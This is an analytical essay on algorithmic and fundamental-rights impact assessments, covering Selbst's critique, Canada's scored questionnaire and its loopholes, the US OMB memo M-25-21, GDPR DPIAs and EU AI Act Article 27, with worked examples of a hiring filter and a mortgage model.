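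Programmers use the term "technical debt" for an early shortcut that creates extra work later. Henriette Cramer and colleagues, whom Selbst cites, describe bias as partly a form of technical debt. Bias is much easier to tackle in a new product than in one that has been running for a while or that works alongside other models.

An auditor who arrived after two years could measure the ten-point gap but might not be able to tell whether the target, the data or the cut-off had caused it. Selbst argues that in a complex system, nobody may be able to identify the cause without a record of the options the designers considered.

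Regulators could use the records too. If thirty vendors each explained how they had tried to close a similar gap, a regulator could compare the attempts and turn the successful ones into guidance. Failed attempts would also be useful, because other vendors could avoid repeating them. Selbst takes this idea from scholars who see regulation as a series of experiments, in which many organisations try their own solutions and a central authority collects the results.

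### What companies do with the duty

Selbst doubts that most companies would use their advantages well. He draws on research into "legal managerialism", the tendency of managers to reinterpret a law in terms of what their organisation already cares about. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers talk more about diversity than about discrimination because diversity is easier to justify on business grounds. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that companies measured privacy by what consumers expected. Ari Waldman found that companies took data security more seriously than consumer privacy because its effect on profits was clearer to them.

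Edelman also traced how a law can lose its force in this way. Legislators impose a vague duty, and employers respond with a new office, a policy and some training. In time, judges come to accept these as evidence that an employer has obeyed the law, even if the workplace is no more equal than before. Selbst expects the same of assessments, because a law that relies on a company's own experts has to leave them room to interpret it.

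He finds signs of it already in studies of people who work on ethics inside technology companies. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees who handle a company's ethical problems. They found that investors put heavy pressure on these employees to treat ethics as protection against losses and to adopt only practices that wouldn't reduce profits. Michael Madaio and colleagues spoke to practitioners working on fairness in AI and found that much of the work was improvised and depended on a few passionate people. These people struggled to justify the resources they needed because fairness didn't improve the figures their managers watched. Dennis Hirsch and colleagues found that companies cared about reputation and consumer trust as much as about social goals.

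These studies are better evidence of the obstacles than of how often people overcome them, since none measured how many designs changed because someone objected. Madaio and colleagues found that a senior executive who made ethics a priority could make a difference, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on who is in charge. At the hiring vendor, an engineer who noticed the problem with length of stay might find a manager willing to delay the launch, or one who asked whether any customer had complained.

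Some companies do more than the law requires. Pulp mills have spent heavily to reduce foul smells that no regulation covered, and large, well-known trucking companies are more likely than their competitors to go beyond environmental rules. Selbst hopes that leading technology companies will take assessments seriously and that others will copy them, as companies in the same industry often do. But Edelman and Waldman both describe companies copying each other's hollow procedures. Selbst concedes that this is likely and that he can't tell how common the better behaviour is. He concludes that a duty to assess will lead to better designs mainly in companies that already want them.

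### Learning from incomplete records

Selbst is more hopeful about the records, because regulators don't need a good record from every company. Once enough developers have explained their problems and how they tried to solve them, another account from a similar company adds little. A regulator could therefore learn a lot even if many companies did the minimum.

This works only if the candid companies resemble the others. Suppose 100 vendors sell hiring filters. Forty report honestly, and the average gap in their error rates is 3 percentage points. The other sixty write something vague, and their average gap is 10 points. A regulator relying on the honest reports would put the problem at 3 points when the true average is

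(40 × 3 + 60 × 10) ÷ 100 = 7.2.

A regulator might still learn a good deal from the forty reports about what reduces a gap. But the reports would be a poor guide to how bad the problem was, which the regulator needs to know before deciding whether to act.

Fear of liability also discourages candour. One response is to keep assessments confidential. European companies don't have to publish their data protection impact assessments, and Selbst suggests that a regulator could read such documents privately and publish a general report on what it had learned. Companies would probably write more freely if competitors and campaigners wouldn't see the result, but Selbst acknowledges that secrecy makes it easier for a regulator to drift into serving the industry it oversees.

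Legislators could also reward good practice. They could let a company skip the full assessment if it built its system in a way a regulator had already accepted. Companies would then have a reason to choose proven designs, to avoid the cost of a full assessment. Legislators could also protect companies that assess properly from some lawsuits, though Selbst warns that such protection can easily go too far.

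His most important recommendation is for the law to set minimum standards. It should specify which harms count and which outcomes a company must achieve, even where these conflict with profit, because managers can reinterpret requirements only where legislators leave them vague. For the hiring vendor, that might mean a maximum gap in error rates. Above the minimum, the company would be free to explain its own approach. The drawback is that companies given concrete rules tend to aim for compliance and treat the regulator as an opponent, which makes them less willing to do more than the rules require.

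I think of this as a substantial retreat from self-assessment.

Someone outside the company would have to set the minimum and check that the company had met it, so the company would still have to answer to a forum. Selbst himself calls assessment laws a second-best approach in the long run. He accepts that some technologies, such as face recognition, may need stronger rules immediately, and that a legislature with only one chance to act might do better to use it on something else.

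### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's rules on self-assessment apply to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). They cover software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests. That includes software that only gives an officer a score or a summary, and even simple rules if they replace human judgement. The guide's examples include a tool that screens résumés, so a department using the hiring filter would have to assess it, even if a recruiter confirmed every rejection.

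The rules have some large gaps. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, as are systems older than April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. National security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they can.

The current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central office that oversees how departments are run, is dated 28 May 2026. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the safeguards in place. The Secretariat's 2024 questionnaire had 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards.

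| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk answers add up to a raw score, which the tool converts to a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, 26–50% at Level II, 51–75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. A department's duties depend on the level. In the 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they included:

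| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
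| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. They must publish the final results and update them on a schedule, or when the system's functions or scope change. The timing fits Selbst's hope that designers will consider harms early, since they see the questions before building anything.

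### What one point can change

Suppose a department gives the hiring filter a raw score of 90:

90 ÷ 169 ≈ 53%, which is Level III.

The department can reduce this by reporting safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The threshold is 61.6 points, so a mitigation score of 62 is enough:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 ÷ 169 ≈ 45%, which is Level II.

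With a mitigation score of 61, the department would get no reduction and the filter would stay at Level III. Under the 2024 duties, that single point would determine whether a human had to make the final decision, whether staff had to take courses, and whether the head of the department had to approve the system.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also says that carrying out mitigation measures doesn't change a project's level. This refers to the measures that the directive requires once a system has its level, so it doesn't contradict the arithmetic. A department with a Level III system can't train its staff and then call the system Level II. The level changes only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

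That still leaves a loophole, because every department completes the assessment twice. Some mitigation questions also cover safeguards that the directive already requires, such as a way for people to challenge decisions. A team could start at Level III with 61 mitigation points, add one more required safeguard, and reach 62 in the second assessment. The filter would then launch at Level II, without the human decision-maker that Level III requires.

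A reasonable argument for the reduction is that it gives departments an incentive to build in safeguards early, but a sharp threshold is a clumsy way to do that. A department that raises its score from 50 to 60 gets no reduction, while one that goes from 61 to 62 gets 15%. A department could also qualify without consulting anyone, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67 points.

The reduction moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between about 87 and 99. A system that scored 110 would drop from 65% to 55% and remain at Level III.

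The weights could also rank a simple system with severe effects below a complicated one with milder effects. Impact questions are worth 52 points and data questions 55. Although no real system would score points only for impact, one that did, with the worst possible answer to every impact question, would score 31% and land at Level II.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Secretariat tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it understates risk when officials don't know the answer to a question about risk.

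Suppose six of the hiring filter's 90 points come from questions about the vendor's training data, and the vendor won't answer them. If the lowest options score zero, the raw score falls to 84, just under 50%, which puts the filter at Level II with no safeguards. Under this rule, investigating a risk may raise the score but can never lower it, so a team that wants a low level has a reason not to investigate.

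The rule makes some sense at the design stage, when a team can't know much about a system that doesn't exist yet. Assuming the worst about every unknown would push many harmless projects into the highest levels. The second assessment should fill in the gaps, and officials must be ready to supply evidence for their answers where applicable. But the rule applies to the second assessment too. A better rule would allow the lowest score for unknowns at the design stage and require the highest before launch, which would give the department a strong reason to get answers from its vendor.

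### Shallow, but cheap and public

Selbst's more basic objection to the Canadian tool is that its questions are fixed. Officials say whether a system uses personal information and whether its data come from several sources. If the answers for a hiring system are "yes" and "no", a regulator still doesn't know why the team used a single source or whether the personal information made the results less fair. Selbst would ask the team to describe all its data, explain why it chose them, and say what effects it expected. He also complained that officials had to name their sector but got the same questions whatever they answered.

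Selbst illustrates the danger of closed questions with a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin. They imagined an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into food, and showed that it could pass tests of fairness, accountability and transparency. A checklist about bias would help ensure that the algorithm chose its victims evenly. Selbst concludes that closed questions may get designers thinking, but that regulators can't learn anything from them that they didn't already know to ask about.

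This criticism is too harsh on the Canadian tool. Selbst notes that some questions have written answers, which appear online although they don't affect the score. The tool also has practical advantages over the open-ended model he prefers. American environmental statements can run to hundreds of pages, and critics have complained that one type reaches a thousand pages with 28 appendices. Answering the tool's 106 questions takes a department far less work, although the Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in several fields. Because every department answers the same questions, researchers can compare systems across government. Departments must also publish the results in English and French, so a union or a rejected applicant can check the answers against what they know.

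The published material can be informative. The Government of Canada released a document with its assessment of a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance. The document explains that the model helps officers prioritise the cases that most affect claimants or the programme, and it lists random manual checks among the safeguards. A claimant who reads this learns that software affects the order in which officers handle cases, and could ask what happens to the cases at the back of the queue.

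The questionnaire is best understood as a way to identify which systems need closer scrutiny. In its guide to peer review, the Government of Canada (2025) says departments must send all systems at Levels II, III and IV to expert reviewers. Shallow questions are acceptable for sorting if they rarely place a dangerous system at too low a level. The scoring therefore matters a great deal, and the rule about unknown answers is a more serious fault than the lack of essay questions.

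The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed strengthening the checks by having reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the software, and use these records to correct problems. This would come closer to the kind of learning that Selbst wants. All of this depends on departments completing the assessment, which was already in some doubt by 2021.

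### Written assessments without a score

Private companies can follow ISO/IEC 42005, a standard that two international standards bodies published in 2025. It offers guidance on when to assess an AI system, whom to involve, and how to document its effects on individuals and society. Each company sets its own thresholds for which uses need closer scrutiny. The standard is voluntary and contains only recommendations. It may help a conscientious company assess its systems better, and could spread good habits in the way Selbst hopes, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to reject an assessment.

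American federal agencies must write an assessment but don't have to calculate a score. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agencies on the president's behalf, set out the rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, also required risk assessments and allowed waivers.

*Memo 25-21* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, applies the duty to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like civil rights, safety, or access to jobs and housing. This can be true even if a human oversees the decision. Unlike the Canadian rules, the memorandum doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so an agency could use a simple points system to reject applicants without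 having to assess the system.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must describe its purpose, expected benefits, data and costs. It must also set out the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, including the effects of not using the system, and schedule later reassessments. A reviewer from the same agency who had no part in developing the system looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and must sign the assessment. The signature is a strength because it identifies a person who knew about the concerns and still went ahead.

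Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the minimum requirements. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". This is awkward because the person who decides whether to relax the safeguards also has the job of promoting AI.

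Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and retired or withdrawn four others from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor responded.

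Waivers were rare, but an agency may not need one if it can change a system's classification. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those decisions may well have been correct, since an office assistant isn't obviously a principal basis for decisions about anybody's rights. But the agencies made the decisions themselves, and each decision removed one of the agency's own duties.

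NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards. But its published inventory showed that the agency was still developing a way to monitor the system and hadn't completed the independent review. FedScoop's reporters could spot the discrepancy because NASA had to publish an entry for each safeguard.

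## The case for assessing effects on rights, one right at a time

Canada's questionnaire adds every answer into a single total, so good answers about a system's data can offset severe effects on people. Many European lawyers think an assessment shouldn't allow this. They want the assessor to judge separately, for each right, whether a system interferes with it for anybody. These rights include equal treatment and the protection of personal data. In the lawyers' view, benefits to other people don't cancel an interference.

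Suppose a bank replaces its mortgage underwriters with a credit-scoring model. Each year 40,000 creditworthy people apply, of whom 2,000 live partly on disability benefits. The underwriters wrongly refused 15% of applicants, whether or not they received these benefits. The model wrongly refuses 30% of applicants on disability benefits, because it treats the benefits as unstable income, but only 10% of the others.

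| Creditworthy applicants | Number | Wrongly refused by underwriters | Wrongly refused by the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On disability benefits | 2,000 | 300 | 600 | +300 |
| Everyone else | 38,000 | 5,700 | 3,800 | −1,900 |
| All | 40,000 | 6,000 | 4,400 | −1,600 |

A rights assessor would start with the top row, where the bank now wrongly refuses twice as many disabled people as before. An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and report 1,600 fewer mistakes.

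This approach is rooted in human rights law. *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, by the European legal advocacy group ECNL, traces it partly to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should identify and address the harm they do to people's rights. A company can't offset a failure to respect those rights by doing good elsewhere. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants the main purpose of the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to be preventing violations, and wants human rights standards to be its benchmarks.

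Rights law still involves weighing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on most rights if they have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary and leave the core of the right intact. The bank could argue that greater accuracy is a legitimate aim, but it would have to show that it couldn't get the extra accuracy without refusing so many disabled people. If its engineers could correct how the model treats benefits and keep the 1,900 improvements, those improvements would not justify the 300 extra refusals.

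### The data protection assessment

Before the AI Act, EU law already required organisations to assess risks to people's rights. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a DPIA when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One listed trigger is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The mortgage model and the hiring filter would both clearly qualify.

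The organisation has to describe what it will do with the data and why. It must then assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates, and how to reduce them. Where appropriate, it should ask the people concerned for their views. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority normally has eight weeks to give advice and can prohibit the processing. An organisation that skips a required DPIA can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

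Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argued in *Algorithmic impact assessments under the GDPR* (2021) that European law already had the basis for an AIA. The GDPR gives individuals rights, such as the right to contest some automated decisions, and separately requires companies to manage their own risks. Kaminski and Malgieri saw the DPIA as the link between the two, because a company that has assessed its system properly has much of the information it needs to explain that system. The bank could explain the model's purpose to the public, its error rates to disability groups, and the reasons for a refusal to the person it refused. Kaminski and Malgieri accepted that the law was weak on publishing assessments and consulting affected people, and wanted companies to do more of both.

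Article 35 supports them, since it refers to "rights and freedoms" in general. The usual objection is about what organisations do in practice. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes a note by the law professor Alessandro Mantelero, who concluded from DPIA practice that "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". Mantelero also thinks that assessors obscure their reasoning about the other rights when they use data protection categories to justify a decision.

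DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form on a Catalan site, combines a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The DPIA part has separate headings for consent, children's data, data transfers, storage and accuracy, while "risks to people" takes up about two pages. A bank could answer all the data questions well and still turn down too many disabled applicants, because it might hold accurate data about their benefits lawfully and securely but draw the wrong conclusion from that data.

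### What Article 27 requires

The FRIA extends the inquiry to the other rights, but fewer organisations have to carry one out. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do so if they deploy a system on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. Any deployer must also do a FRIA for a system that judges people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance.

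The assessment has six required elements. For the mortgage model, the bank might cover them like this:

| Required element | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The model scores each application, and staff send out the decision |
| How long and how often it will use it | Every working day for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those on benefits or with unusual incomes |
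| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusal of disabled applicants; misuse of their account data |
| How humans will oversee it | An underwriter can overrule the score |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | Reopen refusals, handle complaints, suspend the model |

For the fourth element, the bank must consider the information that the model's provider has to supply. The duty applies to the first use of a system, and in similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work when two branches use the same model in the same way. Relying on the provider's assessment would be risky if the provider had tested the model only on people with salaries.

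The bank must update the FRIA if it considers that any element has changed or is out of date, so a bank that doesn't monitor its refusals may never notice a reason to update. The bank must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, by sending it the completed template. The authority can act against dangerous systems, but the bank doesn't need its approval before using the system. The DPIA is stronger on this point, at least for organisations that admit to a high remaining risk.

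Article 27 also doesn't prescribe a method. A bank could list the risk of wrongful refusal without rating how severe or likely it is, and the six elements don't specify when a risk is too great to proceed. The template and the working methods could fill these gaps.

### A later start and a draft template

The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. Legislators explained that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They thought keeping the original date would raise costs too much.

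The argument is stronger for developers than for deployers. A developer has to build a system to technical standards, which is hard before the standards exist. A deployer such as a bank doesn't need those standards to work out which applicants its model rejects. But it needs to know what to put in its notification and where to send it, and in July 2026 it had no official template.

The Omnibus also changed how the two assessments fit together. In the original text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the requirements. The new text lets the deployer refer to sections of the DPIA or copy parts of it into the FRIA. This makes sense for the description of the system, which the deployer would otherwise have to write twice. Reusing the description of risks is more worrying if Mantelero is right about DPIAs, because an assessor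 could copy a narrow analysis of data protection into a document that should cover every right. *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the European Data Protection Board published a draft DPIA template in April 2026, so deployers may soon have two official forms to combine.

The Commission's AI Office published a draft FRIA template on 16 November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template follows the order of the six elements and comes with a draft notice that explains who must do an assessment and when. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to the template. The AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own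 systems, and it plans to turn the final version into an automated online tool.

There is good evidence that deployers need the help. FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts for *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) and concluded that many people who work with high-risk systems don't know how to assess the risks to rights systematically. According to slides from the think tank CSD (2025), awareness had grown somewhat since FRA's 2020 research but was still limited.

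A template could also make matters worse if deployers treated it as a list of boxes to tick. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to do so "inherently dangerous". The template's effect will depend heavily on whether the final form requires the bank to give reasons for its answers.

### Four working methods

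In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University developed the IAMA (Dutch initials for "human rights and algorithms impact assessment") for the Interior Ministry, as a method for Dutch public bodies to use. A team of people with different expertise discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the results. The last part of the assessment deals with rights in seven steps. The team identifies a right that the algorithm affects, checks whether specific laws apply, and judges how serious the interference is. It then asks what the algorithm is for, whether it would achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the aim is important enough to justify the interference.

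The IAMA comes closest of the four to how a court reasons. A team assessing the mortgage model would have to ask whether a simpler model that never reads account transactions would predict defaults almost as well. If so, the team should reject the more intrusive model, even if the intrusion is mild. The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on who does the assessment, since a team that wants to use the algorithm can judge its aim important enough to justify the intrusion.

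The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has a more structured method. It presented its model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025 after trying it on four real cases, and released free software for it in October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right four ratings, and then enters measures to reduce the risk; the software recalculates the remaining risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). APDCAT points out that the results can only be as good as the user's answers.

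The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022), at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote an early proposal for it, and the Council's committee on AI adopted a methodology in 2024. Users first study the context to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. They then involve the people it may affect, assess the risks, and plan how to reduce them. They judge each risk by how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible, and how probable it is. The method is voluntary, and governments can adapt it to their own rules.

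The Commission's research department published the fourth method in May 2026 for scientists who apply for EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides questionnaires for researchers and for the experts who review their projects, examples of how AI can affect rights, and a worked case. As Rijo explains, researchers rate the effect on each right as low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to remedy. The method doesn't turn these levels into numbers or average them across rights.

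The note isn't official EU guidance and doesn't mention the Omnibus, but it would be a reasonable starting point for a bank because Mantelero designed it to fit the AI Act. Mantelero had already set out the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) and also led the working group behind the Catalan model, so the similarity between the Catalan and Commission methods doesn't show that two groups reached the same answer independently. Lenders have begun to develop methods too. In a project involving the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues combined a questionnaire with a rating matrix and tried the method on a system called LoanLens (*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

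### Two rights at the mortgage bank

To use ratings like these, the bank needs a rule for combining likelihood and severity. Suppose severity sets the overall rating for each right, and a low likelihood reduces that rating by one level.

The assessor starts with the right to non-discrimination. The likelihood of harm is high, because the model wrongly refuses nearly a third of creditworthy applicants on disability benefits. The assessor rates the severity as very high, because these people lose homes they could have afforded and the bank can't undo that once the seller has found another buyer. The overall rating is very high.

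The assessor next considers the right to data protection. The model reads a year of each applicant's account transactions, which can reveal medical appointments, union membership or religious donations. The likelihood of some intrusion is high because it affects everyone who applies. The assessor rates the severity as medium because few staff can see the records and the bank deletes them after the decision. The overall rating is medium.

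The bank then stops the model from treating disability benefits as unstable income, which cuts the wrongful refusals from 600 to 240. That is still 40 more than there would have been at the rate for other applicants. An underwriter also reviews each of these refusals within two days, while the applicant may still be able to buy the home. The assessor lowers the likelihood to low and the severity to high, which gives an overall rating of medium.

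To protect account data, the bank gives the model monthly totals instead of individual transactions. But to check that the discrimination has gone, the bank has to know which applicants are disabled, including those who don't receive benefits. Disability status is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The Omnibus now lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The bank collects disability status from a sample of applicants. With these safeguards, misuse is unlikely, but its severity is now high because a leak would expose people's disabilities.

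| Right | Stage | Likelihood | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Before the changes | High | Very high | Very high |
| Non-discrimination | After the changes | Low | High | Medium |
| Data protection | Before the changes | High | Medium | Medium |
| Data protection | After the changes | Low | High | Medium |

The data protection rating is the same before and after, but the risk has changed from a widespread, moderate intrusion to a small chance of a serious one. The bank created this new risk by protecting disabled applicants from discrimination. The risk may well be justified, but someone should have to argue for it, and the table makes that argument hard to avoid.

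### What averaging would hide

Now suppose the bank converted the four levels to numbers from 1 to 4. Before the changes, its two ratings would average (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3, or "high", and the very high risk of discrimination would vanish from the summary. The bank could then add two rights that the model barely affects, such as freedom of assembly and freedom of the arts, and rate both low:

(4 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.

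The model would now be rated a "medium" risk, though the bank hasn't helped any applicants. An assessor who conscientiously looked for every right that might be relevant would lower the score by accident.

The numbers themselves are also arbitrary. Imagine a second bank whose model rates medium on all four rights. Its average is also 2, so the two models look equally risky. But "very high" means only that a harm is worse than "high", and doesn't reveal by how much. If each level counted for twice as much as the one below, the scores would be 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first model would average

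(8 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3

and the second would still average 2. The first model is now clearly worse, though nobody has learned anything new about either.

One drawback of separate ratings is that they don't settle which model the bank should choose when one is worse for equality and the other for privacy. The bank has to decide, and can then give its reasons. If it averaged the ratings instead, it would make much the same judgement when it chose the numbers, but few people would notice.

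Rating rights separately can also miss how effects on several rights add up. A disabled migrant might face a moderate risk of discrimination, a moderate intrusion on her privacy and a moderate obstacle to making a complaint. Each rating looks tolerable, but she bears all three at once, and she may be refused a loan and unable to find out why. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine how well FRIAs serve people who are vulnerable in more than one way, and argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 that the AI Act identifies. After rating each right, an assessor could catch some of the combined effects by following a few typical applicants through the whole process.

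### Can anyone quantify a right?

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it concluded that nobody could quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Yet the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which suggests that risk can be calculated. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) try to reconcile the two positions in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*.

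Supporters of this approach acknowledge that effects on rights are hard to measure. A person whose employer secretly monitors her may lose no money and suffer no injury, but she may become afraid to speak freely. The same interference can matter far more to one person than to another. Free expression, a fair trial and data protection also have no common unit of measurement. Some legal scholars conclude that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms.

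Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already make comparisons. Judges decide how serious an interference is before they ask whether it was proportionate, and sometimes they put a monetary value on it. An EU court awarded one man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent his personal data outside the EU. The award is weaker evidence than it looks, because compensating someone for a violation doesn't make it acceptable. A bank couldn't justify unlawfully sending its customers' data abroad by setting aside €400 for each of them.

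They argue more convincingly that assessors can rank harms without putting a value on each one. A court does this when it finds that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. Over many cases, such decisions could show how much weight judges give to each interest. Gasiola and colleagues suggest combining these rankings with a coarse scale, which is close to what Mantelero's method does. They add that economists treat people's rankings as reflecting underlying quantities. That doesn't help an assessor who has only the rankings, because the comparison between the two mortgage models changed when the levels were spaced differently.

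They also reject the most obvious way of combining probability and severity, which is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

expected risk = sum of (probability × severity).

Suppose a leak of applicants' health records has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a severity of 10,000 points, while a brief delay in processing applications has a probability of 1 in 2 and a severity of 20. Multiplying probability by severity gives each a score of 10, though hardly anyone would consider them equally urgent. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, and think the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor identifies the severe harms before considering how likely they are. An assessor who began by discarding everything improbable would never consider the leak.

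They find support for this in the Act. Its ban on police use of live face recognition in public places doesn't depend on how likely harm is in a given case, although there are exceptions. But they read the Act as allowing rights to be weighed against a system's purpose in some cases. For example, it prohibits systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. They think the harm always outweighs the purpose only when a system damages the recognised core of a right.

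Even with this approach, a company can choose the method that makes its risk look small, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The bank could define the event as a leak while it handles a single application, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If it handles 50,000 applications a year, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99%.

Both figures are correct, but a bank that wanted a low rating would report the first. It could also avoid collecting data on harm and then say that it had never observed any. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking for estimates under more than one interpretation. The Commission could do this fairly easily in the final template by asking for the probability both per decision and per year.

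The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Sceptics can accept a ranking of harms, and Gasiola and colleagues accept that some rights have no monetary value. The more practical question is who sets the scale, because the sensible rules Gasiola and colleagues propose would do little if each deployer could choose its own scale.

### Who escapes the duty

Critics of Article 27 most often object that it covers few deployers. The AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk, but the employer with the hiring filter wouldn't need a FRIA because it is a private company that doesn't provide a public service. A public hospital using the same filter would need one.

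Public bodies and lenders have unusual power over people, who often can't go elsewhere, and this is a fair argument for requiring FRIAs from them first. It is less convincing as a reason to exempt the employer. Defenders of the narrow scope can point out that the employer would almost certainly need a DPIA, and that the filter's provider must manage risks to fundamental rights under a different part of the Act. But the DPIA has the weaknesses that led people to want a FRIA, and the provider doesn't choose the employer's cut-off.

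Organisations may also avoid a FRIA if a provider uses the Act's "filter" to declare that a system on the high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk. FRA wants the Commission and national authorities to interpret this exception narrowly and monitor how companies use it. The exception excludes systems that profile people, so it doesn't apply to the mortgage model.

The exemption for older systems is a bigger gap. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before the cut-off date unless its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus confirms that the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Legislators wrote the explanation mainly with providers in mind, but the exemption refers to "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. A bank that buys an established scoring model in 2028 could therefore argue that it doesn't have to assess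 the model. Public authorities have less room to argue this, because the systems they use must eventually comply.

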